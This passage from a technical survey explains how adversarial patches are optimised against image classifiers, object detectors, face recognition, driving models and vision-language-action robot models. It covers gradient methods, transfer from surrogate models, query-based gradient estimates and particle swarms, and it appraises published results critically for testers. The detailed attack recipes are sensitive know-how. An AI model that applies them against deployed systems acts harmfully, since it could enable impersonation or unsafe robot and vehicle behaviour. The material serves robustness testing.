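Step 4 of the printed algorithm has a small flaw. It compares the loss of the shifted patches, which have the new colours, with the loss of the old colours at the old position. The colour step usually raises the loss by itself, so the patch may move even when it would do better to stay. One more forward pass per step, with the new colours at the old position, would correct this.

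Rao and colleagues report that using one direction doubles the number of forward passes and using four multiplies it by five. The number of backward passes stays the same. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the total time would be about 1.3 times the original for one direction and 2.3 times for four.

The search is also local. A small patch that moves two pixels at a time needs about 100 steps to cross a 224×224 image, and it gets stuck wherever all four neighbouring positions look worse. The usual remedy is to restart from different positions. Restarts matter mostly for hardened models, because Rao and colleagues found that a patch could fool an ordinary network from almost any position.

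Some recent attacks fix the patch's position before optimising its colours. They choose the position using the attention maps of transformer models, which show how strongly each part of the image influences the model's internal processing. *CaptionFool* (2026), an attack on a model that writes captions, divides the image into tiles and picks those selected most often across a batch of images. It then follows a weighted mix of two gradients, one for the loss of the chosen caption and one for a loss on the attention. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention to place the patch first. Its attacker sees only the beginning of a robot's movement and must make one fixed patch for all later camera frames.

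For universal patches, careful placement may not be worth the effort. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) compared random positions with the positions that most affected ResNet-50's output. The influential positions worked slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### One patch for many images

A patch optimised at one position and angle often stops working when either changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation to deal with this. They choose a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, and maximise the average

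E over t from T of log P(target class | t(x'))

Attackers cannot compute this average exactly, so at each step they draw a few random transformations and average the gradients. The gradient has to pass through each transformation, which is easy for rotation and rescaling because each pixel of the transformed image is a weighted sum of original pixels. The backward pass uses the same weights to carry the gradient back to those original pixels.

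Athalye and colleagues used the method for faint noise and for the surfaces of 3D objects, not for patches. They made altered versions of 1,000 photographs, each with a random target class, and Inception v3 gave the target class for 96.4% of random transformations on average. Their best-known object was a 3D-printed turtle, which the model classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many angles and as a turtle in only two.

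Brown and colleagues applied the idea to a patch p a few months later. In symbols, the average they maximised is

E over x, t, l of log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t))

where x is a training image, l a position, t a rotation and rescaling, and A the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it in. One update goes like this:

1. Draw some training images, and for each one a random position, scale and angle.
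2. Rotate and rescale the patch and paste it into each image.
3. Run the images through the model and compute the log-probability of "toaster".
4. Run the backward pass, keep the gradient under each mask, and carry it back through the rescaling and rotation so that it lines up with the original patch.
5. Average these gradients and change the patch so that the log-probability rises.

The next update uses fresh random draws, so no single background or position can shape the pattern for long.

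Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers together: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They tested it at several sizes, each on 400 random images with the patch in a random place. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the models far less often, so the patch's effect didn't come only from adding a toaster to the scene. They advise keeping the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright. They don't give the step size or number of steps.

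Fendley and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' method to make patches for 100 target classes and tested each on 512 images. Patches optimised for a wide range of angles worked better on average but had a lower peak success rate than those optimised for a narrow range. Size mattered most, and success dropped sharply when the patch's side was shorter than 30% of the image's. Patches optimised at large sizes also transferred better to small sizes than small ones did to large. A tester should therefore match the random transformations used in training to the test conditions, because a patch trained for every angle is a weak test of a camera that always stands upright.

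Each random draw also needs its own forward and backward pass. Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021) avoid most of this computation in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* by computing one gradient and blurring it in a way that imitates many small transformations. They report about 99% less computation, but for noise over the whole image. The method assumes that the transformed image stays close to the original, which isn't true when a patch moves from one corner to another.

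### Adding up gradients over several models

*ImageNet-Patch* gives the full procedure that Brown and colleagues left out. It optimises each patch on three classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, starting from random colours and using 20 training photographs from 20 different classes, none of them the target class. In each round, the program draws a random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees and a random shift of up to 68 pixels for every photograph. It pastes in the 50×50 patch, computes the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy on each model, and sums the gradients over all photographs and models. It then updates the patch with a learning rate of 1, using the summed gradient itself rather than just its sign.

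This repeats for 5,000 rounds, so one patch takes 300,000 forward and 300,000 backward passes. That is much more computation than an image-specific attack needs, but the tester only has to do it once.

| Attack | Patch | Optimisation | Forward and backward passes (of each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, *PatchGuard* | 3% of the image | 500 steps at 5 positions | 2,500 per image |
| Rao and colleagues, without moving the patch | 8×8 on 32×32 | 30 runs of 100 steps and 3 runs of 1,000 | 6,000 per image |
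| *ImageNet-Patch* | 50×50 on 224×224 | 5,000 rounds, 20 images, 3 models | 300,000 per patch |

The ten finished patches, each for a different target class, were only moderately successful even on the models used to make them. On 5,000 test photographs, they produced the target class 25.6% of the time on AlexNet, 43.1% on ResNet-18 and 61.0% on SqueezeNet. They also caused many other errors, lowering SqueezeNet's accuracy from 58.0% to 9.4%. On the 12 other models the paper examines in detail, they produced the target class between 0.3% and 10.6% of the time.

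Part of the difference between the three models may come from summing their losses without weighting them, since a model with larger gradients then has more influence on the pattern. *ImageNet-Patch* doesn't test this. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining models in noise attacks and found that averaging the logits worked better than averaging the softmax scores or the losses. Summing losses, as *ImageNet-Patch* does, may therefore not be the strongest choice.

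*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) retested the same patches and found similar success rates, 46.1% on ResNet-18 and 58.0% on SqueezeNet. When the images also contained random noise, the rates rose to about 78% and over 75%. Noise causes errors by itself, so the higher rates don't measure only the patch's effect, but they suggest that tests on clean photographs understate the danger in bad conditions. Ready-made patches are a quick first check, but a model that resists them may still fail against a patch optimised for it.

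### White-box patches on current models

The update rules have changed little since 2017, although the models have changed a great deal. *Vision Transformers* applied a patch method devised for convolutional networks to several transformer classifiers. The patches hid the person in 40% to over 99% of images, depending on the model. The study links these differences to the amount of pre-training data and the training method.

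Much of the newest work concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) optimises its patches on the open vision-language models from which such systems were built. The attacker has full access to these ancestor models but not to the robot's own model. The settings resemble those of Brown and colleagues, with a 50×50 patch placed at random on a 224×224 image. Each update averages the gradients from 32 patched images, made up of eight random draws with four images each. The learning rate rises for 100 steps and then gradually falls, which lets the pattern settle.

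*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacks OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, using the model's weights. Its method, DURA, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the patch look natural. The attacker chooses the action they want the robot to take and doesn't need to know the correct one. The attack reached a 100% success rate on every group of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated test for robot arms.

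In the controls, the same measure gave 23.5% with no patch, because the robot sometimes fails by itself, and 39.5% with an ordinary, unoptimised patch. Optimisation therefore accounts for about 60 of the 100 percentage points. In a trial with a real arm, which had to put a slice of bread into a basket, the arm froze in the attacker's chosen position when the printed patch came into view. It resumed when the experimenters removed the patch, and froze again when they put it back.

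## Working without the weights: surrogate models and estimated gradients

A tester who lacks the model's weights can't run the backward pass, but can still use a gradient method in two ways. They can compute exact gradients on a surrogate model, which needs no queries to the hidden model, but they won't know whether the finished patch transfers until they try it. Or they can estimate the hidden model's gradient from its scores, which optimises the patch against the model being tested but uses part of the query budget at every step.

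### How well patches transfer

The methods in the previous section work on a surrogate without any changes. How well the patch then works on another model varies enormously.

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found that patches barely transferred between models. They optimised a 200×200 patch on each of seven segmentation models for street scenes and tested every patch on all seven, measuring the IoU of the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. SegFormer scored 0.81 with a random patch and 0.45 with the patch made for it. In the 42 combinations where the patch came from another model, including those between three sizes of PIDNet, the score was never more than 0.0023 below the score with a random patch.

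Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found strong transfer between three driving models. They put patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards to make the models recommend a dangerous action. At a pedestrian crossing, the patches succeeded 72% to 84% of the time on the models they were made for and 58% to 72% on the others. However, the comparison runs had no patch, so the experiment doesn't show how often an unoptimised patch would have succeeded.

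A random-patch control can matter a great deal. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, the robot model OpenVLA completed 68.8% of its tasks with no patch and only 49.0% with a random one. Patches optimised on Prismatic-7B, the model OpenVLA was built from, lowered the completion rate to between 33.2% and 41.4%, depending on the loss. Patches from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same language model but a different image encoder, lowered it to about 44%. Patches from PaliGemma-3B, which shares neither part, lowered it little more than the random patch did.

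A surrogate's similarity to the hidden model may matter less for detectors than for classifiers. *SwitchPatch* (2025) found that its patches transferred better between similar classifiers than between dissimilar ones, but about equally well between different detectors.

### Why a patch overfits its surrogate

Many different patterns can fool a surrogate. Some contain features that most models have learned to recognise, while others exploit peculiarities of the surrogate's own weights. Following the gradient can produce either kind, and because a patch's pixels may take any value, the optimiser can reach many patterns of the second kind.

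Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, observed this with patches shaped like spectacle frames. A face-recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close enough. The patch had to make the attacker pass for a chosen person, and the main surrogate model was ArcFace.

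Xiao and colleagues first limited how far each pixel could move from its starting value. As they relaxed the limit, success on the hidden models rose, peaked at around 40 steps out of 255, and then fell. When they started from the chosen person's face instead of the attacker's, success on another model, CosFace, rose from 36.8% to 49.8%. Both versions fooled the surrogate, ArcFace, every time, so testing on it alone would not have revealed the difference.

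### Restricting the patch to natural features

Their remedy was to stop optimising pixels directly. They used StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on photographs of faces, which turns a list of numbers called a latent vector into a picture. Each update works as follows:

1. Generate a face from the current latent vector.
2. Cut out the region under the mask and paste it onto the attacker's photograph.
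3. Compute the loss on the surrogate.
4. Carry the gradient back through the surrogate and the generator, and adjust the latent vector.

The patch can then contain only what the generator can produce. Different face-recognition models respond to facial features in similar ways, so a patch made of these features should transfer better. The table shows how often the attacker passed for the chosen person in high-quality photographs, with ArcFace as the surrogate. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services.

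| Patch | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen person's own eye region, pasted in | 37.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 9.0% |
| Optimised pixels, starting from the attacker's face | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Optimised pixels, starting from the chosen person's face | 49.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 7.5% |
| Optimised latent vector | 58.3% | 46.3% | 34.3% | 17.0% |

Optimising pixels from the attacker's face worked no better than pasting in part of a photograph. The generator did clearly better, and not only because it restricts the search. With a version of StyleGAN2 trained on cars, the patches still fooled ArcFace 98.5% of the time but CosFace only 9.5%.

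A good generator doesn't make up for a poor surrogate. When Xiao and colleagues used FaceNet as the surrogate, the generator's patches succeeded on only 24.5% of the CosFace tests, which is worse than pasting.

### Using several surrogates

An attacker can also optimise one patch on several surrogates, as Brown and colleagues did. Minimising the sum of the models' losses favours patterns that fool all of them over patterns that exploit a peculiarity of one. This helps most if at least one surrogate resembles the hidden model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of noise attacks, generated noise using four convolutional networks together. The noise fooled those networks on 99% to 100% of images, but the transformers Swin and ViT on only 65.3% and 32.2%.

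The attacker has to decide how much each surrogate should count. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* starts with equal weights and adjusts them at every step, so that a model with a large loss doesn't dominate:

αₘ ← αₘ − η·∂L/∂αₘ, where L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …

The derivative of L with respect to αₘ is Lₘ, so the weight falls fastest for the model with the largest loss. This corrects for models whose losses are large only because of their scale. But because the attack tries to lower these losses, a large one can also mean that the patch doesn't yet fool that model, and the rule then shifts effort away from the model on which the patch most needs improvement. An attacker with a few queries to spare can instead set the weights using the hidden model's outputs, as the section on reinforcement learning describes.

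Attacks often transfer better from surrogates trained to resist them, because this training makes the surrogates rely more on features that other models share. Training a robust robot model takes a lot of compute, so *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) simulates one instead. While optimising the patch, it adds faint noise to each training image to counteract the patch's effect on the surrogate, so the patch has to work despite the noise.

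A tester can estimate in advance how well a patch will transfer by leaving one model out of the optimisation. *CAAP* (2026), which attacks palmprint recognition, optimises patches on six models and tests them on a seventh. The tester can also use the seventh model to decide when to stop optimising, because the loss on the other six keeps falling after the patch has begun to overfit.

### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

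An attacker with score access can measure the slope for one patch value directly, by raising it slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the losses. This is the central difference:

ĝᵢ = [L(δ + h·eᵢ) − L(δ − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 for all others, and h is a small step. For the loss L = 1.2v − v² from the previous section, the true slope at v = 0.5 is 0.2. With h = 0.1, the losses at v = 0.6 and v = 0.4 are 0.36 and 0.32, and the formula gives 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. A forward difference, which compares the raised value with the current one, gives (0.36 − 0.35)/0.1 = 0.1, half the true slope. But it uses fewer queries, because the loss at the current patch needs measuring only once for all the values.

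A 20×20 colour patch has 1,200 values, so one full central-difference gradient takes 2,400 queries, and a budget of 10,000 queries allows four steps. *ZOO* (2017), an early noise attack based on this formula, targeted Inception v3, whose input images have 268,203 values. One full gradient for such an image would have taken 536,406 queries.

ZOO therefore measures and updates only 128 randomly chosen values at a time. It also optimises a 32×32 noise pattern and enlarges it to fit the image, which cuts the number of values to 3,072. Even so, ZOO used 384,000 queries per image over 1,500 rounds, and it caused an error on 88.9% of images. For one particularly difficult picture of a bagel, getting the model to label it a grand piano took about 3.9 million queries.

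Enlarging a small pattern suits patches well. A 20×20 patch made of a 5×5 grid of coloured blocks has only 75 values, so estimating a full gradient takes 150 queries, and 10,000 queries allow 66 steps. Such a patch can't contain fine detail, but a camera might blur that anyway.

The step h can also be too small. ZOO used 0.0001, but an 8-bit image can't store a change smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004. If the service accepts only 8-bit images, or rounds its scores to a few digits, both queries may return the same score, which makes the estimated slope 0.

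### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used this method for noise attacks. Applied to a patch, one step works like this:

1. Draw a random direction u, with one normally distributed number for each patch value.
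2. Query the model with δ + σu and with δ − σu, where σ sets the size of the change.
3. Multiply the difference between the two losses by u, so that a direction in which the loss rises counts positively and one in which it falls counts negatively.
4. Repeat for n directions and average the results.
5. Take a signed gradient step with this average and clip the patch.

In symbols, the estimate is

ĝ = 1/(2nσ) · Σ [L(δ + σuᵢ) − L(δ − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ

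With fifty directions, each step takes 100 queries, so a limit of 10,000 queries allows 100 steps. But each gradient estimate is very noisy. For a patch with 1,200 values, it points about 78 degrees away from the true gradient, and an estimate 90 degrees away would be useless. If the gradient's entries are all about the same size, the estimate has the right sign for about 58% of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

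It is still more efficient than central differences. With 58% of the signs right and 42% wrong, a signed step makes about 16% of the progress of an exact one. A hundred such steps make about as much progress as 16 exact steps of the same size, whereas central differences allow only four exact steps.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) notes that a step with random directions takes the same number of queries whatever the size of the image. However, the gradient estimate becomes less accurate as the image grows. Fifty pairs give a much worse estimate for a 50×50 patch, which has 7,500 values, and it takes about 310 pairs to bring the estimate back to 78 degrees from the true gradient. Keeping the patch small or coarse therefore saves queries with this method too.

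Ilyas and colleagues made Inception v3 output a randomly chosen class for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. The median rose to 49,624 when they could see only the top class and its score. With label-only access, they added random noise to each image many times and used the target class's average rank in place of a score, which took a median of 2.7 million queries. These are old results for faint noise, so they don't predict how many queries a patch attack needs today, but they show that estimating gradients from labels can take far more queries than estimating them from scores.

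### ZO-AdaMM and BB-Patch

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ZO-AdaMM*, reduce the noise by combining estimates from successive steps. Their method draws one random direction u of length 1 and uses a forward difference:

ĝ = (d/μ)·[L(δ + μu) − L(δ)]·u

Here d is the number of patch values and μ the size of the change. Each step takes two queries. The method then updates three running records and the patch, value by value:

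m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ĝ

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ²

v̂ ← max(v̂, v)

δ ← clip(δ − α·m/√v̂, 0, 1)

This is Adam with an estimated gradient and, as a safeguard, a v̂ that never decreases. Averaging recent estimates in m partly cancels their random errors, and dividing by √v̂ keeps one extreme estimate from changing the patch too much.

Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges more slowly than its exact-gradient version by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of variables. For 1,200 variables, that factor is about 35. They also show that the usual way of keeping the variables within their limits can stop the search at a wrong answer. Their counterexample limits the sum of two variables, but a patch has a separate limit for each pixel value, so the projection they recommend is the same as ordinary clipping.

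*BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) applied ZO-AdaMM to universal patches and averaged the loss over random transformations. The patches lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 68.0% to 34.2% for ResNet-50, from 64.1% to 35.9% for VGG16 and from 68.2% to 35.9% for MobileNet.

These results are hard to judge because Kumar and colleagues don't report the number of queries or the patch size, and didn't test an unoptimised patch. The transfer results are also strange, because the patch made on ResNet-50 left the three models with accuracies of 34.21%, 34.22% and 34.21%, although VGG16 is normally about four points less accurate than the others. On photographs of drivers, their patch beat a white-box patch on four of five models, which suggests that the white-box attack was badly tuned.

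The printed algorithm also mistakenly subtracts the loss of the image without a patch, instead of the loss with the current patch. The difference then includes the patch's whole effect as well as the effect of the small change. Because the formula divides by μ, this adds a very large random error to every estimate.

### Averaging over images and views

Averaging the loss over many images and views requires more computation from a white-box attacker, and more queries from an attacker who estimates gradients. The table shows what an attacker can do with 10,000 queries when optimising a 20×20 patch.

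| Estimate | Queries per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Central differences, 1,200 values | 2,400 | 4 |
| Central differences, 5×5 coloured blocks | 150 | 66 |
| ZO-AdaMM, one direction | 2 | 5,000 |
| NES, 50 pairs | 100 | 100 |
| NES, 50 pairs on 20 images | 2,000 | 5 |
| NES, 50 pairs on 20 images in 5 views each | 10,000 | 1 |

An attacker can avoid most of this by drawing a new image and view for each pair of patches instead of testing every pair on all of them. Each step still takes 100 queries, but the estimate becomes noisier. Both patches in a pair must appear in the same image, at the same position and in the same lighting, because otherwise the difference in loss mostly reflects the change of scene.

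Published query counts may leave this multiplication out. Fernandez and colleagues report about 6,000 queries for each driving patch, based on 150 steps with 20 pairs per step. But they also averaged each candidate's loss over five transformed views, so if each view needed its own call to the model, the real number was about 30,000.

### PatchBandit: choosing position, colours and size together

Estimated gradients share a limitation with exact ones: they can't move or enlarge the patch. PatchBandit, the detector attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, adds a separate method for each. It makes a new patch for every image, starting with a small one in random colours, and then repeats these steps:

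1. Choose a position from a grid by Thompson sampling.
2. Make several random variations of the patch, paste each one there and query the detector.
3. Reward each variation by how far it lowers the confidence of the image's original top class, and move the patch's colours towards the variations with above-average rewards. This is NES without pairs, so each variation costs one query.
4. Stop if the best variation meets the success rule on the plain image.
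5. Enlarge the patch to the next size if the reward hasn't improved for a set number of rounds.
6. Update the position model with the best reward.

Thompson sampling balances trying new options against using ones that have worked. PatchBandit represents each position with four numbers describing how close it is to the object, how much texture it covers and whether it touches the image's edge. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Each round, it draws one set of weights from this distribution and picks the position with the highest predicted reward. Early draws differ widely, so it tries many positions, but its choices become more consistent as evidence accumulates.

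MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested it on YOLOv5, which finds and labels objects in one pass; Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them; and YOLOS, a transformer.

| | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 77.5% | 89.7% | 59.1% |
| Median patch area | 8.32% | 0.92% | 8.32% |
| Median queries, main table | 1,079 | 177 | 290 |
| Median queries, second table | 49 | 8 | 290 |
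| Success rate without the position features | 78.9% | 89.6% | 61.3% |
| Success rate with a fixed patch of 14.8% | 71.1% | 79.6% | 55.4% |

The growing patch succeeded more often than the large fixed patch and usually covered less of the image. Enlarging it sooner halved the median number of queries on YOLOv5, to 529, without lowering the success rate.

The position features, though, made almost no difference, which undercuts the paper's conclusion that placement plays a key role. They also use the object's true bounding box from the dataset, which a real attacker wouldn't have, although the detector's own box would probably work instead.

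Besides giving conflicting query counts, the paper reports a confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, although its success rule requires a drop of at least 0.25. If 0.075 is a typical drop, 89.7% of images can't have met that rule. Testers can reuse the design, but should measure for themselves how many queries it needs.

PatchBandit argues convincingly that success under random transformations must not be treated as success on the plain image. Suppose a detector's confidence in an object is 0.05 in nine transformed views and 0.80 in the plain image. The average is only 0.125, but the detector still finds the object in the image the camera delivers. The paper therefore counts success only on the plain image and records results on the transformed views separately.

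Conversely, a patch that works on one plain image may fail when the camera moves. In a small trial with a printed patch, YOLOv5 classified a bottle as a chair and then, from a slight angle, as a television monitor. It still recognised two other bottles, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but misplaced their bounding boxes. Neither result would count as a successful attack under the paper's rule for digital images.

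### ColorFD: using differences to decide where to search

Finite differences can also show where to put a patch. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attacks detectors that find aircraft in satellite images, using four small plain-coloured squares per aircraft. It first slides a coloured window across the aircraft's box, tries several colours at each position and records how the detector's confidence changes. It marks the region with the strongest response, leaves the colour there and repeats the search to find the next region. An evolutionary search, explained in a later section, then chooses the squares' positions and colours within these regions.

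A block of solid colour is too large a change for this to be a gradient estimate in the strict sense. Its effect is easier to measure than that of ZOO's tiny steps, but the method takes many queries. With 100 window positions, eight colours and four regions, for example, the probing alone would take 3,200 queries per aircraft.

On 407 aircraft, the probing raised the share that went undetected from 71.5% to 78.9% with the detector YOLOv3u and from 70.8% to 79.6% with YOLOv5u, but lowered it from 95.1% to 88.2% with Faster R-CNN. Guo and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN's final scores contain too little information about its first stage, where it proposes regions. Another possible explanation is that the unrestricted search was already finding good positions outside the marked regions.

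They then combined the regions found on 306 similar jets into one map, mostly covering the wings and the front of the fuselage, and restricted three of the four squares to it. This needed far fewer queries than probing each aircraft and beat the unguided search on all three detectors (99.3% against 97.4% on Faster R-CNN). The reported percentages are consistent with a test on the same 306 jets that supplied the map. An attacker who built the map from other aircraft might gain less, and would also have to count the queries used to build it.

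## Particle swarm optimisation: searching a few patch parameters with scores alone

An estimated gradient can recolour a patch but can't move it or change its outline, which is why PatchBandit and ColorFD each needed a separate method for choosing positions. Particle swarm optimisation treats position, size and outline as numbers and adjusts them together. The tester only has to turn the model's scores into a single number, called the fitness, that measures how well a candidate patch works. Kennedy and Eberhart introduced the method in 1995 as a model of how flocks of birds look for food.

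### One step of a swarm

Each particle is a candidate patch written as a list of numbers, for example its horizontal position, its vertical position and its width. The program keeps three lists for every particle:

- x, the particle's current numbers
- v, its velocity, or how much each number changed in the last step
- p, its personal best, meaning the numbers that have given this particle its best fitness so far

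It also keeps g, the global best, which is the best list that any particle has found. In each iteration, the program queries the model with every particle's patch, updates p and g, and then moves each particle:

v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Suppose one of the numbers is the patch's horizontal position in pixels. The patch is at x = 40 and moved 4 pixels in the last step. This particle did best at p = 50, and the best particle in the swarm did best at g = 70. With ω = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, the new velocity is

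v = 0.7·4 + 1.5·0.4·(50 − 40) + 1.5·0.6·(70 − 40) = 2.8 + 6 + 27 = 35.8

and the patch moves to 40 + 35.8 = 75.8. It has overshot both best positions, and this is how a swarm explores new ground. If 75.8 turns out to be no better and the random factors stay the same, the patch drifts on to 80.2 and then swings back to 56.0.

The inertia ω is the share of its old velocity that a particle keeps. A high value makes particles search more widely, and a low one lets the swarm settle quickly. The constant c₁ sets the pull towards the particle's own best position, which keeps particles searching in different places, while c₂ sets the pull towards the global best, which gathers them together. The program draws new random values of r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1 at every step, so two particles in the same situation don't follow the same path.

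Many versions reduce the inertia during the run. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, give the usual rule:

ω = ω_end + (ω_start − ω_end)·(1 − t/t_max)

Here t is the current iteration and t_max the last one. If ω falls from 0.9 to 0.4 over 50 iterations, it is 0.65 halfway through. Mosli and colleagues also got better results when they gradually weakened the pull towards each particle's own best position and strengthened the pull towards the global best.

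### How a swarm stalls

When a particle's current position is both its own best and the global best, both differences in the formula are 0 and only ωv remains. With ω = 0.7, the velocity then shrinks to less than 3% of its original size in ten steps. If the whole swarm has gathered at that point, it stays there, even if a much better patch exists elsewhere.

A swarm can also stall at the start if every candidate receives the same fitness, because p and g are then arbitrary and give the particles no useful direction. This happens when a service reports scores for only a few classes and the attacker's target class isn't among them.

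The simplest remedy for a swarm that has stopped improving is to restart it from new random positions. Mosli and colleagues instead doubled the step size after five iterations without improvement, occasionally changed some of a particle's numbers at random, and gave up after 20 iterations without improvement.

### What a run costs

Every particle needs a query in every iteration, for each image and each view of it:

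queries = particles × iterations × images × views

A swarm of 30 particles therefore makes 1,500 queries in 50 iterations for one image in one view, counting the starting positions as the first iteration. Optimising a universal patch over 20 images in five views each raises the total to 150,000. An attack on a single image can stop at the first success, so the average number of queries is often far below the limit.

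Judging each particle on a few randomly chosen images saves queries, but the program keeps p and g until something beats them, so a lucky score can steer the search for a long time. Suppose a patch leaves the detector with an average confidence of 0.50 but scores 0.40 on an easy batch of images. A better patch, with a true average of 0.45, will usually fail to replace it. The tester should use the same images and views for all candidates, or regularly measure the global best again.

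### Why particles hold few numbers

A 20×20 colour patch has 1,200 values, and a swarm gets only one fitness score for each candidate patch. If a candidate improves 620 values and worsens 580, the score shows only the net effect, and the other particles move towards the bad values as well as the good ones. An attacker who estimates gradients has the same difficulty, but reduces it by averaging over many random directions.

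The search is also limited if r₁ and r₂ are the same for every number in a particle's list, because each new patch is then a mixture of the patches and velocities the swarm began with. Apart from the effects of clipping, thirty particles that start at rest can vary the patch in at most 29 independent ways, out of a possible 1,200. Drawing separate random factors for each pixel removes this limit but breaks smooth areas into speckle. Thirty particles are usually enough to avoid the problem when the list has four or even twenty numbers.

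A compact description can also include choices that have no gradient, such as whether the patch covers a certain square. The program stores each choice as a number between 0 and 1 and rounds it before drawing the patch, but many moves then have no effect. If the cut-off is 0.5, for example, a change from 0.2 to 0.4 produces the same patch.

Describing a patch with a few parameters also limits what the attack can achieve. A swarm that places plain blocks can do no better than the best arrangement of blocks, so its failure is only weak evidence that the model would withstand a patch whose pixels can vary freely.

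### Coloured glasses and a ten-person face recogniser

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used a particle swarm to try to make Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, misidentify one given person as another. They trained the service to recognise ten people. For each photograph, it returned the three most likely names with confidence scores.

Each of the 25 particles was a pair of glasses with smoothly varying colours, drawn onto the photograph. This is closer to a search over raw pixels than the later attacks are, although the smooth starting patterns narrowed it. The swarm minimised

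f = rank × (top score) / (target's score)

where rank is the target's place among the three names. If the target came second with a score of 20 and the top score was 60, f would be 2 × 60/20 = 6. Success gives the lowest possible value, 1. If the target wasn't among the three names, f was fixed at 50, so the swarm could stall as described above.

To get round this, if the target was missing from the results for the original photograph, Sharif and colleagues first used the swarm to impersonate the second most likely person. Whenever a new name appeared among the three returned, they started the next run from the glasses that had produced it and targeted that person. They allowed up to 15 runs of 50 iterations each, or 18,750 queries in total.

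The attack succeeded in all three attempts on each of four pairs of people, with averages of 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries. The lowest average is exactly one query for each of the 25 particles, so the random starting glasses apparently already included some that worked. Even 134 queries amount to little more than five iterations. Because there were only ten people to choose from, random colours alone might have done nearly as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

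### When the starting positions are enough

In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues (2023) provide a clearer example of success with little searching. They simulated a translucent coloured strip on a camera lens to mislead YOLOv5, a traffic-sign detector. The strip isn't strictly an adversarial patch, because the scene shows through it, but the search works the same way. Each particle describes the strip's position, colour, width and opacity, and its fitness is the detector's confidence, with lower values being better. In the tests below, Tiliwalidi and colleagues fixed the width and opacity and optimised only the position and colour.

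| Width, as a share of the image | Opacity setting | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40.07% | 342.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 93.75% | 82.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 98.53% | 35.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 100% | 8.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 100% | 1.23 |

An attack that needs 1.23 queries on average has nearly always succeeded with its first random guess. A wide, nearly opaque strip hides most of the picture, so almost any colour works. The swarm could only have helped much in the upper rows, and a 100% success rate is not evidence that the optimiser is good.

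Their settings also make the swarm move in large jumps. They fixed r₁ and r₂ at 1, with c₁ = 1.6 and c₂ = 2.0. A particle at rest 10 pixels from a point that is both its own best and the global best would therefore move 36 pixels towards that point and land 26 pixels past it.

### HOTCOLD: outlines and positions for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat, so a warm or cold block appears in its image as an area of one shade. The attacker therefore has no colours to optimise and can choose only the blocks' positions and outlines. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a swarm of 100 particles to make these choices and hide people from a detector.

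A particle contains a 3×3 grid of on/off values for the outline, and the coordinates of each patch's top-left corner. All the patches share one outline, so with four patches a particle has 9 + 8 = 17 numbers. The swarm minimises

L = objectness + λ·(growth in patch area)

with λ = 3 in the main tests. The second term is 0 whenever the area shrinks or stays the same. It penalises growth but not size, so a large patch carries no penalty once it has stopped growing.

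In the main test, four patches, each with a width and height equal to 12% of the person's height, hid 40.4% of the people YOLOv5 had detected without them. The table gives the success rates for the attack and for random positions adjusted by hand so that the patches didn't overlap.

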